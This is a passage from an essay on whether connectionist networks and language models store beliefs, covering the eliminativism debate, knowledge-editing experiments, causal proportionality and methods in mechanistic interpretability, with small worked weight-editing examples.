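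Goldsmith thinks that scientists, not models, put forward theories, and that the scientist's job is to find out which properties of a model matter. His example is a study of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people make errors of both appearance and meaning, so they might read "cat" as "cot" or as "dog". A damaged network had produced the same mixture of errors. In 1993 David Plaut and Tim Shallice varied that network's layout, its training and the way they tested it, and the mixture hardly changed. In every version, the activity for each familiar meaning formed a resting state that the network tended to settle into. This shared property gave them a theory of the errors that nobody could have got from the first network alone.

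### The argument against beliefs

People usually explain one another's actions by citing beliefs and desires. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if networks of a certain kind turned out to be the best models of human memory, there would be no such things as beliefs. Eliminativism is the view that beliefs do not exist. In that case, they thought, beliefs would be like phlogiston, a substance that chemists once used to explain burning and later concluded did not exist. Beliefs would not be like the planets, which astronomers still accepted as real after finding that Ptolemy had been badly wrong about them. Ramsey and colleagues did not argue that the networks were good models, and thought it was too early to tell.

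The argument depends on what common sense says about beliefs. A man can wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. A person can also reason from one belief without using another that supports the same conclusion. Suppose Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Common sense allows that he may have used only his belief about the train.

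To show that some networks don't work this way, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small one, Network A, to distinguish ten true sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", from six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight input units coded the animal and eight the property; dogs were coded as 11000011 and fur as 00001111. After training, the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, although it hadn't been trained on either sentence.

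Network B learned the same 16 sentences and one more, "Fish have eggs". Many of its weights differed from Network A's, and no part of it corresponded to the extra sentence. In both networks, every answer depends on many weights, and each weight affects the answers to many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it "simply makes no sense to ask" whether one stored fact played a causal role in a particular answer. They also argued that the possible networks that know dogs have fur have no feature in common that connectionist theory can describe. Connectionism would therefore not support the common-sense view that people who believe dogs have fur form a natural group.

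Comparing the two networks doesn't isolate the effect of the extra sentence, because networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even when they learn the same sentences. To find out what the extra sentence changed, one would have to start both networks from the same weights, or teach Network A the extra sentence.

Ramsey and colleagues also considered whether a belief could be a pattern of activation. They rejected this because people go on believing that kangaroos are marsupials when they aren't thinking about kangaroos. A belief could instead be a lasting disposition to produce that pattern, but they saw no way for one disposition in such a network to be active while another was idle. They conceded that their argument would be "seriously undermined" if someone discovered that the network stored its facts separately in some hidden way.

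### Three replies

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed identifying which belief caused an act by asking whether the person would still have done it without that belief. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, gives the example of someone who sees a car crash and calls an ambulance. The person would not have called without believing there had been a crash, but would have called even without believing that cats have fur. The test doesn't require each belief to have its own place in the network.

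Stich objected that the test fails for Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion because of the fact about the train. If he had not known it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so the test wrongly implies that the fact about the train was not the cause. Clark later gave up the idea that beliefs have to be straightforward causes, as Stich (1994) reports in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*. In *Beyond Eliminativism*, Clark argues that a good higher-level description can group together physically different mechanisms. Talk of beliefs might do this even if it does not pick out separate states inside a person.

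Smolensky replied in 1995 that Ramsey and colleagues had missed the beliefs because they looked only at lists of numbers. If we treat a network's weights or activations as a point in space, a belief corresponds to a region of that space. This is easiest to see in a network like theirs but without hidden units. "Dogs have fur" activates eight inputs, and the network accepts the sentence if the weights from those inputs add up to more than a threshold. "Dogs have paws" activates six of those inputs and two others. The sentences share most of their weights, but a network can accept either one without accepting the other. Two networks with very different weights can both be in the region for "Dogs have fur", so they have something in common. This answers the complaint about natural groups, but it doesn't show which of Clouseau's beliefs he used.

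Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, found a gap in Ramsey and colleagues' argument. They infer that a belief can't be a cause because no separate part of the network stores it, but a state spread over many parts can have effects too. Geneticists, for example, say that a gene causes sickle cell anemia and treat the gene as a distinct thing, although the complex of molecules that makes it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Egan also cites a very simple network, built by Forster and Saidel, in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread over many parts.

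Stich came to doubt that the question of whether beliefs exist has an answer. Even if common sense is wrong about many features of beliefs, concluding that they don't exist requires a theory of what words refer to. If a word refers only to things that fit nearly everything people say about them, very little exists. If it can refer to something that people have described quite wrongly, perhaps phlogiston exists and is oxygen. Stich concluded that no theory of reference is correct for such cases. It is better to ask whether a network stores facts so that one can act or change without the others, because an experiment can answer that.

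### Changing one fact

Kevin Meng and colleagues did such an experiment on language models in 2022. A model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle" until the model no longer gave this answer, then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring the MLP layers in the middle of the model, at the last token of the name, was especially effective at bringing back "Seattle". They then changed the weights of one such layer so that the model would output, for instance, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The edited model usually gave the new answer to reworded questions too, and its answers about most other facts stayed the same.

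The grid of numbers that stored "Ann sees Bill" shows how it is possible to change one fact when all the facts share the same weights. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. The Eiffel Tower comes in as (0.6, 0.8) and the Colosseum as (0.8, −0.6), while Paris is the output (1, 1) and Rome is (1, −1). Four weights are enough to store both locations:

| | Weights before | Weights after the edit |
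|---|---|---|
| First output | (1.4, 0.2) | (1.4, 0.2) |
| Second output | (−0.2, 1.4) | (−1.4, −0.2) |
| Eiffel Tower gives | (1, 1), Paris | (1, −1), Rome |
| Colosseum gives | (1, −1), Rome | (1, −1), Rome |

The edit adds (−1.2, −1.6) to the weights for the second output. For the Colosseum, this changes the output by −1.2 × 0.8 + 1.6 × 0.6 = 0. The edit changes only the stored location of the Eiffel Tower, even though every weight helps to store both facts. We can also tell which fact produces the output, because when the input is the Eiffel Tower, the share of the weights that stores the Colosseum's location contributes exactly zero.

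This is the kind of hidden separate storage that Ramsey and colleagues said would undermine their argument. But the storage is separate only if the inputs are at right angles. Suppose the input for the Louvre is (0.8, 0.6), close to the input for the Eiffel Tower. The edit then also changes the Louvre's output, from (1.24, 0.68), which is nearest to Paris, to (1.24, −1.24), which is nearest to Rome. Meng's method uses statistics about the layer's usual inputs to reduce such side effects.

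Finding where a fact matters is also different from finding where to change it. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that the place identified by restoring activations was almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. An edit can override a fact later in the model and leave the original information intact. A successful edit therefore shows that a model's answers about one fact can change while its answers about other facts stay the same, but not that the fact was stored in the edited layer. These experiments also used models much smaller than those of 2026, and they are not direct evidence about human memory.

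### Causes that fit their effects

Ramsey and colleagues were right that every weight in their network contributed to the output. Whether this rules out beliefs as causes depends on what counts as a cause. In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning it should include everything required for the effect and nothing more.

Suppose a bolt in a bridge snaps suddenly, and the jolt makes the bridge swing and collapse. If the bolt had given way slowly, the bridge would have stood. "The bolt snapped" is too general to be the cause, because it also covers slow snapping. "The steel bolt snapped suddenly" is too specific, because a zinc bolt that snapped suddenly would have done the same damage. The best description of the cause is "the bolt snapped suddenly". All three describe the same event, but they differ in what they imply about other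 cases.

The right description of a cause also depends on which effect is being explained. Suppose someone decides to pour milk while a machine monitors their brain and beeps when it detects one exact pattern of activity. Many other patterns could have carried out the same decision and led to the pouring, so the decision explains the pouring better than the exact pattern does. But the exact pattern better explains the beep, because the machine would not have beeped if a different pattern had carried out the same decision.

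The same reasoning applies to a language model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Suppose researchers find a feature with a strength of 7.3 and try some changes (the numbers are invented):

| Change | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Paris |
| Lower the feature to 5.1 | Paris |
| Lower the feature to 4.9 | Lyon |
| Slightly alter thousands of other activations | Paris |

Like the steel bolt, the full list of activations is too specific, because countless slightly different lists would also produce "Paris". "The feature was active" is too general, because the feature is still active at 4.9, which is too low to produce "Paris". "The feature was above 5" is the best explanation of this answer.

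"It knows the capital of France" is a worse explanation of this one answer, because a model that did not know might still have guessed the French city mentioned most often in its training data. It better explains why the model answers correctly in several languages and also gives Paris as the likely home of a new ambassador to France. The feature may not be active in some of those cases. To explain why the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.913 rather than 0.912, we may need almost the full list. Explanations in terms of weights and explanations in terms of knowledge can both be right because they explain different things.

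Yablo's account also requires that the effect would not have happened without the cause, so it has the same trouble with Clouseau as Clark's test. If another part of the model would have produced "Paris" without the feature, as often happens with self-repair, the feature seems not to be the cause. No one can hold Clouseau's memory of the hotel fixed, but researchers can remove a feature from a network while holding the backup at its original level of activity. If "Paris" then disappears, the feature caused the output.

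### Putting several methods together

An explanation in terms of one feature still leaves out how the feature arose and what the rest of the network does with it. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, criticize most work on explainable AI for answering narrow questions one at a time, such as which part of a picture influenced a decision. They want researchers to coordinate several strategies, as biologists do: break an ability into simpler ones (decomposition), find the parts responsible for each (localization), and rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition).

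Their main example is the work on curve detectors in InceptionV1. The researchers sorted units into families by what they responded to, then traced connections back to the input to see how early units for lines contributed to later units for curves. A unit that responds to curves might be detecting only a few particular curved objects, so they tested the units with artificial curves in different colors, filled and unfilled. In the last step, recomposition, they built curve detectors by hand. The learned circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, but the researchers could describe what it does in a few sentences.

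Kästner and Crook argue that the extra effort is worthwhile because tests can't cover everything a system will meet. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A method that highlights the important part of the picture would mark the label without explaining why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who examined CLIP's units found some that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and makes it possible to predict others like it. The case is convincing, but explaining one weakness is much less than understanding how a system works "as a whole", which is what Kästner and Crook want.

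Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a stricter definition. A mechanistic explanation has to meet four conditions:

- It is about the model itself, not the larger system of prompts and tools around it.
- It refers to things that really exist in the model, not just to useful fictions.
- It follows the causes step by step from input to output, without gaps.
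- Evidence could show it to be false.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. The three rules for the doors are only behaviorally faithful to the door network.

This distinction is useful but not sufficient. A complete printout of the activations matches the model perfectly but explains nothing, so an explanation also has to be short enough to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, and describe explanations as a kind of compression. They also argue that each model has a single ideal explanation. Even if they are right, the many circuits that fit exclusive-or suggest that researchers may not be able to recognize it. The first condition also excludes much of what people now want explained,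 since an AI agent's behavior depends on its tools and other agents as well as the model.

### Present, used, and for what

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask what researchers can justifiably conclude from each kind of evidence. They draw on the history of neuroscience and on studies of artificial networks.

Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier, to predict some property from a network's activations. If the probe can predict which country a sentence is about, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Similarly, scientists can decode the category of an object a person sees from activity in many visual areas, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how the person will classify the object. To show that a network uses the information, a researcher has to remove or change it and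 see whether the later steps change as expected.

A network can also use a part without anyone knowing what the part does. When scientists suddenly silence one brain region in a zebra finch, they disrupt its song at once. If they permanently destroy the region, the song soon recovers. The sudden silencing had upset other regions, so its effect on the song was poor evidence of what the silenced region did.

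The "Paris" feature shows how to separate possible roles. Suppose researchers copy it into other prompts, strongly enough to override what is there. Three ideas about its role predict different answers:

| Role of the feature | "The capital of Italy is" | "The main language of Italy is" |
|---|---|---|
| Represents France | Paris | French |
| Asks for a capital city | Rome | Rome |
| Promotes the word "Paris" | Paris | Paris |

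The question about language shows whether the feature represents France or just promotes the word "Paris". Getting "Paris" as the capital of Italy is consistent with both.

We can know what each part of a network does without knowing how the parts depend on one another. When researchers briefly silenced one side of a movement-planning area in mice, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover in time. Apparently each side can maintain the plan and restore the other, which studying one side alone could not have shown. Hu and colleagues also recommend checking which parts of an explanation still hold in other conditions or after retraining. In some circuits, the components change but the algorithm they carry out stays the same, which suggests that these circuits are better explained at the level of the algorithm. Different ways of measuring the same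 network can also give different pictures of it, so the evidence for an explanation includes how the network was measured.

These principles make it easier to see what a result leaves open, but they don't determine how large an effect must be or when a researcher has checked enough, since both depend on what the explanation is for.

### How much is enough?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They add that people also have to choose how to measure precision, and that both choices depend on their goals.

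Someone who only wants to predict a model's average error can use a scaling law and ignore the mechanism. Predicting answers to unusual questions takes more, but a rule of thumb about the model's behavior may be enough if it holds up on new cases. To repair a model, an engineer needs to know which change will fix the fault and what else it will affect, but doesn't have to understand the rest of the model. Hase's results show that the place where the fault appears may not be the best place to fix it.

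Certifying a system as safe is harder, because it involves a claim about everything the system might do. Under the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law, people who oversee a high-risk system should "fully understand" its capacities and limitations. No one today can fully understand those of a large language model in the sense Kästner and Crook have in mind. They acknowledge that mechanistic research takes considerable resources and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. In such cases, they suggest requiring some degree of mechanistic explanation before AI is used, and they count the resulting delay as an advantage because it gives policymakers time to respond. A partial explanation can reveal a danger, as it did with CLIP, but can't show that there are no others.

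Researchers who use a network to learn about human minds also need evidence from people. Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis about the world, because the model may have solved the problem in its own way. Plaut and Shallice's resting states are a good hypothesis about deep dyslexia because they predict errors that doctors can look for in patients. Engineers repairing a network can ignore whether people use the same mechanism, but they need details that psychologists can mostly ignore.

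### When explanations at different levels compete

Two explanations of a network at different levels compete if they predict different results for the same change to the network, not just because they use different words. "The network counts open doors" and the list of its weights and thresholds predict the same results after any change, so they don't compete.

An experiment can refute the claim that the door network follows the three rules only if we specify which parts carry out which rule. Suppose each hidden unit carries out one of the two rules that give the answer yes. Removing a unit should then spoil the answer for one door and leave the other alone. But removing h1 makes the network answer no whichever door is open, and removing h2 affects only the case where both are open. The hidden units therefore don't carry out the rules in this way, although the rules still describe the task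 correctly.

Explanations that mention beliefs can be tested in the same way. If an edited language model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it should also say that the tower is in Italy and name it when asked for landmarks in Rome. If the edit only linked the tower's name to the word "Rome", those other answers may not change. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested such consequences in 2023 and found that the editing methods of the time often failed to change them. It was therefore usually too generous to say that an edited model believed the new fact. To find out whether this is also too generous for facts learned in training, researchers would have to find what the answers to several related questions have in common inside the model, change that, and see whether all the answers change together.
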